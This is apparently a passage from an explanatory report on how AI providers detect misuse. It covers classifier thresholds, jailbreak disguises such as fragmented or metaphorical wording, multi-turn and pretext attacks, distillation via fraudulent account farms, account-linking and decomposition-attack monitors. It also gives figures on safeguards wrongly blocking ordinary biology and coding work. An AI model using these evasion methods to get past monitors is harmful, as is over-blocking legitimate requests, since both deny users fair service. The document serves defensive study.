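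Every classifier makes mistakes, and its threshold determines whether it more often flags harmless requests or misses harmful ones. Suppose a classifier's scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on −2 for harmless security requests and +2 for harmful ones, and a good disguise lowers a harmful request's score by 1. The provider could set the threshold halfway between the two groups, at 0, or more cautiously at −1.

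| | Threshold at 0 | Threshold at −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests blocked | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| Harmful requests missed, undisguised | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| Harmful requests missed, disguised | 15.9% | 2.3% |

With the cautious threshold, a disguised attack is no more likely to get past the classifier than an undisguised one was before, but the provider blocks seven times as many harmless requests.

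Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this zone of deliberately blocked, probably harmless requests a "safety margin", and says the company made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic sells the same model to everyone as Fable 5, with strong safeguards, and gives it to a small group of vetted organisations as Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards.

When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model, the system passes the request to an older, less capable model and tells the user. Anthropic reported in its launch announcement that this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that the figure includes justified handoffs as well as mistaken ones, so it is an upper limit on the disruption to honest users.

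That is an average over all users, most of whom presumably never mention a virus of either kind. It also can't be compared directly with the research system's 0.05%, because a session contains many exchanges. If each exchange had an independent 0.05% chance of being flagged, about 2.5% of sessions with 50 exchanges would contain at least one flag.

Outside testing found that the safeguards blocked questions on some subjects far more often than others. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* put 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic test to the model, apparently before the August update to the biology classifier. The safeguards blocked 43 of them, including all 15 on high-school biology, one of which was about natural selection in giraffes, but only 11 of 15 on virology. They blocked none of the 45 on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics, and none of the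 15 on computer security. The computer security result is mildly reassuring for people who study security, but 15 questions are too few to rule out a block rate of 10% or more, and exam questions that test recall are very different from requests for working code.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. If the higher score excludes refusals, the safeguards refused about two in five questions.

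Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September 2026. The announcement, *Made with Fable 5.1*, says that people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. It also describes the change as 60% fewer false positives, but false positives are only the mistaken interventions. Part of the drop came from a policy change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in software, though not to write exploits for them. Allowing more requests reduces interventions even if the classifier gets no better at telling attackers from defenders.

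The safeguards still measurably reduced performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, scored 60.9%. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards interrupting unrelated tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models confirms that the company kept a wider safety margin because the new model was better at hacking. The safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5, a less capable Claude model.

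Passing flagged requests to a weaker model makes all these mistakes more bearable, because a wrongly flagged customer still gets an answer. It also makes correct flags less effective, because the attacker's request still reaches a model, which may refuse it or may only be less helpful. According to paddo, every successful attack in the system card's tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model.

By contrast, OpenAI's escalating checks can cause an organisation that keeps triggering flags to lose access. A security firm might well rather get a weaker answer than risk losing access.

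### What disguise gets through

The most obvious disguise is to hide the wording. Cunningham and colleagues found two ways of doing this that got past the older classifiers. Some testers scattered pieces of a harmful question through otherwise innocent material, so the input classifier didn't detect it. Others got the model to answer in substitute terms or metaphors, so the output classifier didn't flag the answer.

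Disguising a request's wording makes the model less accurate, because it has to handle the disguise as well as the question. Cunningham and colleagues applied two such disguises to GPQA Diamond questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without a disguise, 32.3% with one of them and 49% with the other. Guessing would score 25%, since each question has four options. Relative to that baseline, the first disguise removed most of the model's ability on these questions and the second removed about half. The researchers expect that attackers can find disguises that reduce accuracy even less.

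A disguise that fools a text classifier may still fail against a probe. To give a useful answer, the main model has to work out what the question really means, and a probe may detect some trace of that meaning in the model's activations. But determined attackers can adapt to probes too. Kramár and colleagues report that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adjust to the defence, and cite other work arguing that a significant reduction may be impossible.

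Attackers can also spread harmful content over a long conversation in which no single message looks bad. A classifier that scores each message alone would probably miss this, while an exchange classifier has the earlier messages in view. The difficulty is that long conversations are unlike most of the examples that classifiers train on. Kramár and colleagues included attacks spread over several turns in their training data and still list them as a problem that they have not fully solved. (An attacker who divides a task among separate requests or accounts can escape an exchange classifier completely, and that calls for different methods.)

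Anthropic tested Fable 5 against an automated attacker that had 400 turns to get help with a short hacking task and could restart or go back whenever the safeguards blocked it. Fable 5 resisted better than the company's earlier public models. Most of the tasks were simple, and some were no harder than encrypting files on a remote server. At launch, Anthropic had not seen a successful jailbreak on more complex and realistic tasks.

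An outside partner tested Fable 5 with single harmful requests about planning attacks, writing exploits and evading defences. The model complied with none of them, with or without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. This shows that jailbreaks copied from the internet no longer work well, but it is weaker evidence about skilled attackers who invent their own.

Attackers can also disguise a request with a false pretext, without hiding any of the text. For example, an attacker may openly ask for help with a break-in but claim to be a penetration tester whose client has agreed to it. Anthropic says sophisticated actors do something similar in biology by making dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. The effect of pretexts is hard to measure because an honest user could write the same request.

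### Finding and closing the gaps

Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. Its first priority is universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour, and a minor one unlocks only requests that fall within the safety margin and are probably harmless.

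Companies can find jailbreaks early by running bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting them. Before Fable 5's launch, an external bounty produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing, but the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, made progress towards one in a brief testing period. Anthropic reported no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak for the later Fable 5.1. Critical is the top level of the company's own scale, so this does not rule out less serious jailbreaks.

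Once a provider knows about a jailbreak, it can retrain the classifier to recognise it. Anthropic had to do this in a hurry in June 2026. Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

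The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

Anthropic maintained that the technique had not given access to anything dangerous. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. One of those models was Opus 4.8, which received the requests blocked on Fable 5. Fallback can withhold only abilities that the weaker model lacks, and the new classifier was diverting people to a model that could do the same thing, at least in Anthropic's tests.

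In a similar disagreement, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 and obtained information on subjects including cybersecurity and explosives. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the hacker's post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of the model's safety systems.

Part of the trouble is that the industry has no agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has proposed a scale, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, that runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on four scores:

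- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- breadth, or how many different offensive tasks it works on
- ease of weaponisation, or how little effort it takes to turn the method into a working attack
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could learn the method

The sum of the scores sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 regardless of its other scores. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it had led a model to find the flaw before anyone else could, but it would be rated CJS-0 today because every scanner already detects Log4Shell.

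The Amazon case would probably also rate at or near zero if Anthropic's account of it is right, even though it took two models off the market for more than two weeks. That is a good argument for an agreed scale, and for having someone other than the model's maker do the scoring, since capability gain is the score that matters most and the maker has an interest in finding it low.

Retraining can fix a known gap, but new models keep making unknown gaps more dangerous. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Three weeks later Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Evidently the company doesn't think its present filters are good enough for its next models.

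### When the text is not enough

Even a classifier that correctly interpreted every request, including those disguised by code, metaphor or a long conversation, would have to give two identical messages the same score. For example, it couldn't distinguish a security tester with a signed contract from an intruder who copies the tester's request for help getting from one machine on a company's network to another.

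Suppose 1,000 such messages arrive, 990 from testers and 10 from intruders. Blocking them all stops the 10 intruders but also obstructs 990 people doing their jobs, while allowing them all lets the intruders through. No threshold does better, because the text doesn't show who is asking or what they have permission to do. Anthropic makes the same point about its high-risk category, which covers much of the daily work of security professionals. In practice, the messages will rarely be identical, and details such as the target's name may help distinguish them, but an attacker who knows this can omit or invent those details.

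AI companies can separate the two groups by finding out who their customers are. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets defenders apply for models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards. When Fable 5.1 came out, the programme covered certain Opus and Sonnet models, and Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes an expanded programme that lets organisations working on cybersecurity apply for Mythos. A parallel programme serves life scientists.

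Vetting lets a provider keep a strict threshold for the public without blocking every professional, but it doesn't help unvetted students or independent researchers. Fable 5.1 still passes unvetted users' requests for penetration testing and exploit writing to weaker models.

Vetted access also makes some accounts much more valuable to steal. A thief with a verified security firm's API key would get a model with fewer safeguards, and an attack would be hard to distinguish from the firm's normal usage.

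## How does a provider tell that many accounts belong to one operator?

A usage baseline covers one customer, and a content classifier usually checks one conversation at a time. An operator who spreads work over thousands of accounts can evade both, so the provider also has to work out which accounts belong to the same operator.

The best evidence comes from campaigns to copy models. Developers often make smaller versions of their own models through distillation, which means training one model on another's replies. Anthropic and Google prohibit outsiders from distilling their models without permission. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had collected over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, it attributed another 151 million exchanges, made between May and July, to Alibaba,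 the Chinese technology group behind the Qwen models. At its peak, the Alibaba campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts.

### Small loads

The 3,500 Alibaba accounts made 3 million exchanges a day, or about 860 per account, which is one every 100 seconds. The chatbot company in the earlier example sends 40,000 requests a day on a single key. A limit of 500 requests a day would have stopped the Alibaba accounts, but it would also have cut off the chatbot company after about 18 minutes.

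Most of the other campaigns used each account even less. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reports earlier figures for Alibaba from an Anthropic letter. The remaining rows use figures from Anthropic's September report, which also covered the electronics maker Xiaomi and the AI company Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Average per account per day |
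|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | 1 | about 860 |
| Zhipu, June | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | about 280 |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | over 28.8 million | almost 25,000 | 45 | about 26 |
| Xiaomi, March and April | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 20 | about 13 |
| Moonshot, relaying its customers' requests | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | about 6 |

These averages are accurate only if every account was active for the whole period, which is unlikely because Anthropic was banning accounts and the operators were replacing them. But even if Alibaba's 25,000 accounts had each lasted only a day, they would have averaged about 1,150 exchanges per account, which is not unusual for a business customer.

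### What the accounts have in common

Payment and network records are the most direct evidence. Anthropic found that accounts in the DeepSeek campaign shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic, which suggested that software was balancing the load between them. Alibaba's operators hid such links better, using virtual cards, disposable email addresses and residential proxies, which relay traffic through home internet connections, for their first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts.

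Network evidence can matter even when the text looks innocent. Anthropic described a Chinese app studio that used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on over 20 dating apps. Its instructions to the model read like ordinary role-play, and no single exchange showed that the people on the other end were being deceived or charged. But the studio sent its API traffic through a proxy in the United States, and most of the accounts it used were tied to known proxy networks.

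Sign-ups can also show a pattern. Okta examined an AI video company whose free trial attracted over 105,000 automated sign-up attempts in about three years. They came from only 251 network addresses, an average of about 420 each. Some of the company's sign-ups also used throwaway email domains.

Timing is harder to disguise, because the operator needs some way to choose which account sends the next request. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) studies how to link accounts through the behaviour of the dispatcher, the software that makes this choice. For example, a dispatcher that uses each account in turn would give them all a similar load. Load varies far more among independent customers, as the *ServeGen* data showed.

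Accounts run by one operator may also react to an event together. When Anthropic released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, the operators redirected nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours. Many honest customers also try a new model on its first day, so switching is weak evidence about any one account, but it is stronger evidence when thousands of accounts switch and keep asking the same kinds of question.

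Prompts were especially revealing in the copying campaigns. One example from Anthropic casts Claude as an expert data analyst and asks for "complete and transparent reasoning". One such prompt is harmless, but Anthropic saw similar prompts arrive tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a similar campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Gemini. The prompts included an instruction to keep the model's reasoning in the user's language, apparently to copy its reasoning ability in languages other than English. Google recognised the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning, but did not say how many accounts were involved.

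A provider can measure how similar two prompts are by compressing them, since a compression program saves space on anything it has already seen. The normalised compression distance is

NCD(x, y) = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

Here C(x) is the compressed size of text x, and xy is x followed by y. Suppose two prompts compress to 300 and 310 bytes. If they are variations on one template, the joined text might compress to 340 bytes, for a distance of 40/310, or 0.13. If they are unrelated, the joined text might compress to 595 bytes, for a distance of 0.95.

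*Compression-Based Behavioral Similarity for Open-World Sybil Discovery on Ethereum* (2026) applies this measure to the transaction histories of cryptocurrency wallets to find people who pose as many users. The study looks at behaviour because these people can hide payments between their wallets by routing them through intermediaries. An AI provider faces the same difficulty when an account farm gives every account its own card.

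Repetition would have been much less useful for linking Moonshot's accounts. According to Anthropic, the company secretly forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude and showed them the replies as if they came from its Kimi model. Real people with unrelated problems wrote those requests, and each account sent only about six a day.

An intruder also needs far fewer requests than a company copying a model, so shared tools and targets probably matter more than repeated prompts for linking accounts used in attacks. Anthropic found several clusters of suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, each with its own tools and ways of working, and concluded from their methods and objectives that they belonged to one operation. One affiliate was building a shop for stolen payment cards, disguised as a French police website, and worked on it through the stolen key as well. Two accounts are unlikely to be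 working on such an unusual project by coincidence.

### From pairs to clusters

Most of these signals prove little on their own. To combine them, a provider can give each kind of match a weight:

weight = log₁₀(share of same-operator pairs that match / share of unrelated pairs that match)

If 50% of same-operator pairs share a network address, and 0.5% of unrelated pairs do, a shared address has a weight of log₁₀(50/0.5), or 2. Suppose that shared sign-up patterns, matching activity and near-identical prompts each have a weight of 2 as well, and payment cards from the same batch have a weight of 3.

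The provider starts with the chance that two accounts picked at random have the same operator. Suppose a service has a million accounts and one operator runs 1,000 of them. About 500,000 of the 500 billion possible pairs then share that operator, or one in a million, which is −6 on the same scale. If the signals are independent, the provider can add their weights to −6. A result of 0 means even odds, 1 means ten to one in favour, and 2 means a hundred to one.

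In the following invented case, one operator runs accounts A, B, C and D, while E and F belong to innocent customers.

| Pair | What they share | Total weight | Chance of one operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Network, sign-up, activity, prompts | 8 | 99% |
| B and C | Payment, activity, prompts | 7 | 91% |
| C and D | Payment, sign-up, prompts | 7 | 91% |
| B and D | Payment, prompts | 5 | 9% |
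| A and C | Activity, prompts | 4 | 1% |
| A and D | Prompts | 2 | 0.01% |
| E with A or B | Network | 2 | 0.01% |
| F with any of the four | Prompts | 2 | 0.01% |

No single match comes close to proving that two accounts share an operator. Even the shared payment batch, taken alone, leaves odds of a thousand to one against it. But if the provider links every pair of accounts with at least a 90% chance of sharing an operator, the links form a chain from A through B and C to D, with E and F left out.

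The graph matters most for A and D. Compared directly, they have no more in common than A and F do, but they end up in the same cluster because each has strong links to accounts in between. F matches all four accounts on prompts, but adding up those matches would be a mistake because they are one coincidence repeated four times.

Errors also accumulate along a chain. If the three links are independent, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99 × 0.91 × 0.91, or about 82%. For a chain of ten links at 91% each, the chance falls to 39%. A more cautious provider would add to a cluster only accounts that have strong links to several of its members.

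People who look for fake reviewers and propaganda networks have long worked this way. *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (2026) lists methods that look for shared traces, synchronised activity, and networks of similar behaviour. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes FraudSquad, a fake-review detection system that can identify accounts that post at the same times and write alike.

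### Clusters of innocent people

Suppose 30 people attend a programming workshop. They open accounts within the same hour on the venue's Wi-Fi, start and stop work together, and paste in the same prompt from the tutorial. Every pair of accounts shares a network, a sign-up pattern, activity and prompts, for a total weight of 8, the same as A and B. The provider would therefore link all 435 pairs at 99% and group 30 separate users into a nearly perfect cluster.

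The calculation is wrong because the signals aren't independent. Being in one room explains all four matches, so together they should count as little more than one match. A shared office causes a milder version of the problem, since its tenants may use one network address and keep similar hours.

Unrelated customers can also match because they use the same popular software. As a rule of thumb, a match on a trait can favour a single operator by a factor of at most 1 divided by the share of customers who have the trait. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, a prompt template that one customer in ten uses therefore has a weight of at most 1, while a template found in one account in 100,000 could have a weight of 5. Providers need to keep updating these weights, because a template can go from rare to common in a day if somebody posts it on a popular forum.

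Unit 42 found that many proxy resellers, often called "transfer stations", run on a few open-source programs. SOCRadar, a security company, cites an audit by the German research centre CISPA in which 11 of 17 unofficial APIs ran on the same two programs. A trace of that software in a request may help to show that the request came through a reseller, but it does little to show which one.

Sign-up patterns can also mislead, because two operators who buy from the same account farm may look like one. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes a specialised trade in which these farms acquire accounts in bulk, verification services supply phone numbers for sign-up checks, and brokers create false identities.

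Crude signals harm honest users most when a provider relies on them alone. Okta reports that Anthropic built a fingerprinting system to detect account abuse in Asian time zones, and that Anthropic said it would remove the system after developing other detection methods. A time zone can contain hundreds of millions of people, so a shared time zone should count for very little when linking accounts.

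Correctly linking accounts to one operator doesn't reveal the operator's intent. Some users of open-source AI programs ask for a feature that rotates between their keys to avoid hitting request limits, and copying campaigns use the same kind of dispatcher. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) warns that a customer who tests a model from ten accounts looks like someone copying it.

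### Finding patterns without a list of suspects

A provider that can't link the accounts can still pool everybody's queries and look for coordinated shifts in topic. The same study tested a monitor that does this on real chat traffic, with simulated campaigns spread over many accounts. It detected campaigns that resembled training datasets in 86–100% of weeks, with about 2% false alarms. Monitors that looked at each account separately caught essentially none.

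A provider that knows a campaign exists must still find its accounts. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* cites a content test that identified only 12–31% of the accounts in a campaign, though 94–100% of the accounts it flagged did belong to it. In a campaign of 5,000 accounts, the test would find between 600 and 1,550. The provider could then follow payment, network and timing links from those accounts to the rest.

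Anthropic introduced Clio in 2024 to reveal patterns that nobody thought to search for. A Claude model first writes a short summary of each conversation, with instructions to leave out personal details. Another model turns each summary into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. A clustering algorithm then groups summaries with similar embeddings. Claude gives each group a title and description, and arranges the groups under broader headings for analysts to browse. Clio drops groups with too few people or conversations, to avoid exposing individuals.

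In one case, Anthropic's analysts used Clio to find a network of automated accounts writing spam to manipulate search engines. The individual conversations didn't obviously break the rules, but the similar prompts stood out once Clio grouped them.

Clio groups conversations by topic, so it is most useful when misuse is large enough to form its own topic. It is less suited to finding a small cyberattack. Its privacy threshold can hide a group of three accounts working on one break-in, and its summaries may place them among thousands of legitimate security testers.

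### Putting a name to a cluster

Software can flag accounts that may belong together, but human investigators have to identify who runs them. Anthropic says it used request metadata to trace activity to particular researchers at DeepSeek, and that metadata also matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, it compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own services.

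Resellers make this harder because the person running the accounts isn't the one writing the requests. Anthropic found one reseller relay with logins from proxies that were also used by an account farm it had already banned. The relay served more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom was drafting a grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. Anthropic found the relay through links between accounts, but could tell its customers apart only by the content of their requests. Poison Claude, the reseller that pooled free cloud credits, had 881 users when Okta checked. In February, Anthropic described a far larger proxy network, which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed requests meant to copy a model with other customers' requests.

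A campaign's reported size therefore depends on which requests the investigators assign to it. In its June letter, Anthropic counted 28.8 million Alibaba exchanges up to 5 June, an average of 640,000 a day. Subtracting all of them from the later total of 151 million leaves at least 122 million for the eight weeks to the end of July, or about 2.2 million a day. Either the campaign more than tripled its pace, or Anthropic later linked traffic it had missed the first time.

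Anthropic made these attributions itself, and outsiders can't check them without the account records. In a September 2026 advisory, three US agencies also accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Zhipu and StepFun) of copying American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The advisory makes the claims more credible, but it may not be independent confirmation, because the agencies could have relied partly on the providers' data.

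None of the six responded to requests for comment on the advisory. Alibaba had also not replied in June when the state-run Global Times asked about Anthropic's letter, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic later named SenseTime too, saying the company had bought records of other people's conversations with Claude to use in training.

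In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry called the American accusations groundless and distillation a common practice, and said that some US companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The spokesperson mostly defended distillation and didn't address the evidence about fake accounts. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the US agencies accept that distillation has legitimate uses but object to the scale and the methods.

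Google's report attributes the campaigns it describes to researchers and private companies around the world but doesn't name any of them, so none can reply to the accusation.

### Banning a whole pool

When a provider bans accounts one at a time, the operator can replace them. Google reported in May 2026 that attackers were automating registration and cycling through accounts to get around usage limits. Anthropic says that when it bans one account in a large proxy network, a new one takes its place. It therefore tries to attribute suspicious accounts to a specific organisation first, so that it can act against all of them together. If an operator had 5,000 accounts, banning 100 would remove 2% of its capacity and might show it which habits had led to their detection.

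The drawback of waiting is that the campaign continues while investigators map it. At Alibaba's peak, a day's delay meant another 3 million exchanges. In a cyberattack, a day's delay might mean another victim, so a provider has much more reason to cut off an intruder's known accounts at once and look for the others afterwards.

A provider can also use both approaches at once. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* cites a provider's statement that its classifiers ban tens of thousands of copying accounts, often within two hours of the start of a campaign, with a false positive rate below 0.1%. At that rate, up to 1,000 of every million honest accounts could still be wrongly banned.

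When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the operators quickly moved their traffic to a second pool. The US advisory describes, in more general terms, systems that automatically switch to another route when a provider blocks one.

A move like that gives the provider new evidence, since accounts that suddenly become busy just as a pool closes are good candidates for the next cluster. It can also reveal links between customers. Some accounts in Alibaba's second pool carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi too, so the pool probably belonged to a reseller that served all three.

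But the provider can follow the traffic only if the new accounts resemble the old ones in some way. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) concludes that effective protection requires either having independent evidence that links identities or making it hard to create new ones and try again.

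## Can monitoring stop a harmful task split into harmless requests?

An attacker can also hide the purpose of a single job by splitting it across several accounts. Suppose a harmful program needs three components, A, B and C, each of which honest programmers request every day. The attacker requests A from one account, B from another and C from a third, then combines the answers on a private computer. Researchers call this kind of split task a decomposition attack.

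A filter that judges one request at a time can't solve this, just as it can't distinguish a security tester from an intruder who sends the same message. Allowing all three requests gives the attacker the whole program, while blocking C also stops every honest programmer who needs it.

The provider therefore needs stateful monitoring, which judges each request together with earlier ones. How well that works depends mostly on which earlier requests the monitor can connect to the new one.

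### What splitting gains an attacker

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, measured both how much splitting helps an attacker and how easily a monitor can detect it. The attacker in their study has a weak model that will answer anything, and access to a strong model that refuses harmful requests. They define the help that the attacker gets as

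uplift = share of harmful tasks completed with the strong model's help − share the weak model completes alone

To measure this, the researchers needed questions that the weak model got wrong and the strong models refused. They had GPT-4.1 write 4,800 candidates, and only 50 biology questions passed the filtering, along with some on cybersecurity.

GPT-5 got 1.3% of the biology questions right when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them. The best conventional jailbreak raised that to 18.7%, and splitting raised it to 50.6%. Splitting had no such advantage against models that refused less, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, where it reached 82% and the best jailbreaks reached 88.7%. It therefore seems most useful against the most cautious models. These figures come from 2025 models answering multiple-choice biology questions, so they are a poor guide to how much splitting helps with hacking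 today.

The researchers measured detectability by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. They tested Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, on one prompt at a time.

| Detector | AUC for jailbreaks | AUC for pieces of split tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard as released | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Llama Guard trained on examples of the attack | 0.89 | 0.76 |

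They then gave the monitor a memory for each user. It scores every prompt the user sends, keeps up to 30 of the most suspicious, and has a language model read them together whenever a new prompt arrives. The AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the trained Llama Guard as the reader, but from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model.

Keeping the most suspicious prompts works better than keeping the most recent ones when an attacker also sends many innocent prompts. Suppose 10 of a user's 400 prompts are pieces of a harmful task. The latest 30 prompts would contain fewer than one of those pieces on average. The 30 most suspicious would contain about three, if the suspicion scores follow bell curves with an AUC of 0.76. A reviewer would still have to notice those three among 27 innocent prompts. Brown and colleagues found that such dilution could still greatly increase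 false alarms for every classifier they tried.

This memory also works only if the provider can trace all of an attacker's prompts to one user. If A, B and C come from three unconnected accounts, each account's memory holds only one harmless request.

### With the whole conversation in view

Split requests are easier to detect when the attacker makes them all in one conversation. *One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes TurnGate, a monitor that reads the whole conversation, including the reply the model is about to send. It looks for the point at which that reply would complete what an attacker needs. Blocking earlier would cut off people who are only curious, and once the reply is sent, the attacker already has the information.

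The researchers trained and tested TurnGate on simulated conversations about chemistry and hacking. Half were attacks that gradually gathered the information for a harmful task, and half were innocent. TurnGate missed 17.7% of the attacks, while Llama Guard missed 99.8%. TurnGate also interrupted 16.6% of the innocent conversations. It should interrupt everyday traffic less often, because the researchers chose innocent conversations that used the same technical language as the attacks.

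TurnGate did worse in two harder tests. A version trained only on chemistry missed about half of the hacking conversations, while one trained on hacking missed 21%. An automated attacker that could adapt to what the monitor blocked raised its success rate from 26% after one round of attempts to just under 68% after five.

### Searching everybody's traffic

If the pieces come from separate accounts, the monitor has to find them among everyone else's requests. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) cites a campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. The attackers used Claude Code against thirty targets, and separate software divided the work into innocent-looking tasks. Anthropic later identified the operation by combining evidence from different sessions.

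Their monitor tries to do this while each request is still waiting for an answer:

1. An ordinary monitor gives the request a suspicion score.
2. Another model turns the request and its context into an embedding, and the system finds the existing cluster with the most similar embedding. If none is similar enough, it starts a new cluster.
3. The cluster keeps its most suspicious requests, whichever accounts they came from.
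4. If the new request is suspicious enough, or the cluster has built up enough evidence from different sessions, a language model reads the related requests together and decides whether to refuse the new one.

The system stays fast because it compares each request with a summary of each cluster instead of with every earlier request. About 99% of requests had almost no extra delay.

To test it, the researchers built an attack in which one model directed GPT-5.2 agents through hacking exercises and each agent received only its own part. They mixed these sessions with 10 or 100 times as many harmless ones, mostly programming and web tasks.

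| Harmless sessions per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless sessions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One session at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Clustering | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One session at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | One session at a time | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Clustering | 85.0% | 4.30% |

Clustering also caught attacks about 30% earlier. However, its advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew, and a provider's real traffic probably contains far more than 100 harmless sessions for each harmful one. In the invented service with 10 million sessions, blocking 1.47% of the harmless ones would affect 147,000 of them.

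Six testers with full knowledge of how the monitor worked then spent two months attacking it. They found that changes in wording could scatter one campaign across neighbouring clusters and delay its review, so the researchers had the monitor check several related clusters at once. To the researchers' surprise, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people developing a jailbreak tend to try variations of it from different accounts. Brown and colleagues conclude that their monitor helps against attacks spread over many accounts but doesn't solve the problem.

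Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) went further in *TwinGate* and used no account information. They trained a small model to give similar embeddings to pieces of the same harmful task, even if the pieces had no obvious connection. TwinGate blocks a request if its embedding is close enough to that of an earlier one. A second model recognises near-repeats of requests already checked and reuses the earlier decision, so that a popular harmless question isn't mistaken for a coordinated attack.

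TwinGate blocked at least one request in more than 76% of the split tasks, while blocking fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. An automated attacker succeeded 99% of the time without a defence, about 9% of the time against TwinGate, and at most 18% of the time when it had full knowledge of the system. Further attempts hardly helped the attacker, probably because the failed ones gave TwinGate more evidence.

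These results look much better than expected from the argument about A, B and C, probably because the harmless traffic in both tests was mostly unrelated to the attacker's task. Neither test deliberately included honest users who wanted the same components the attacker was collecting.

### Identical logs

Sun then led *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, a study that did include such users. It distinguishes a linkable group, a set of requests the provider can tell belong together, from an "access coalition", the person or people who can combine a set of answers. The two often differ, because one attacker may control several linkable groups, and a group may contain many unrelated people, as when a company sends all its users' requests under one API key.

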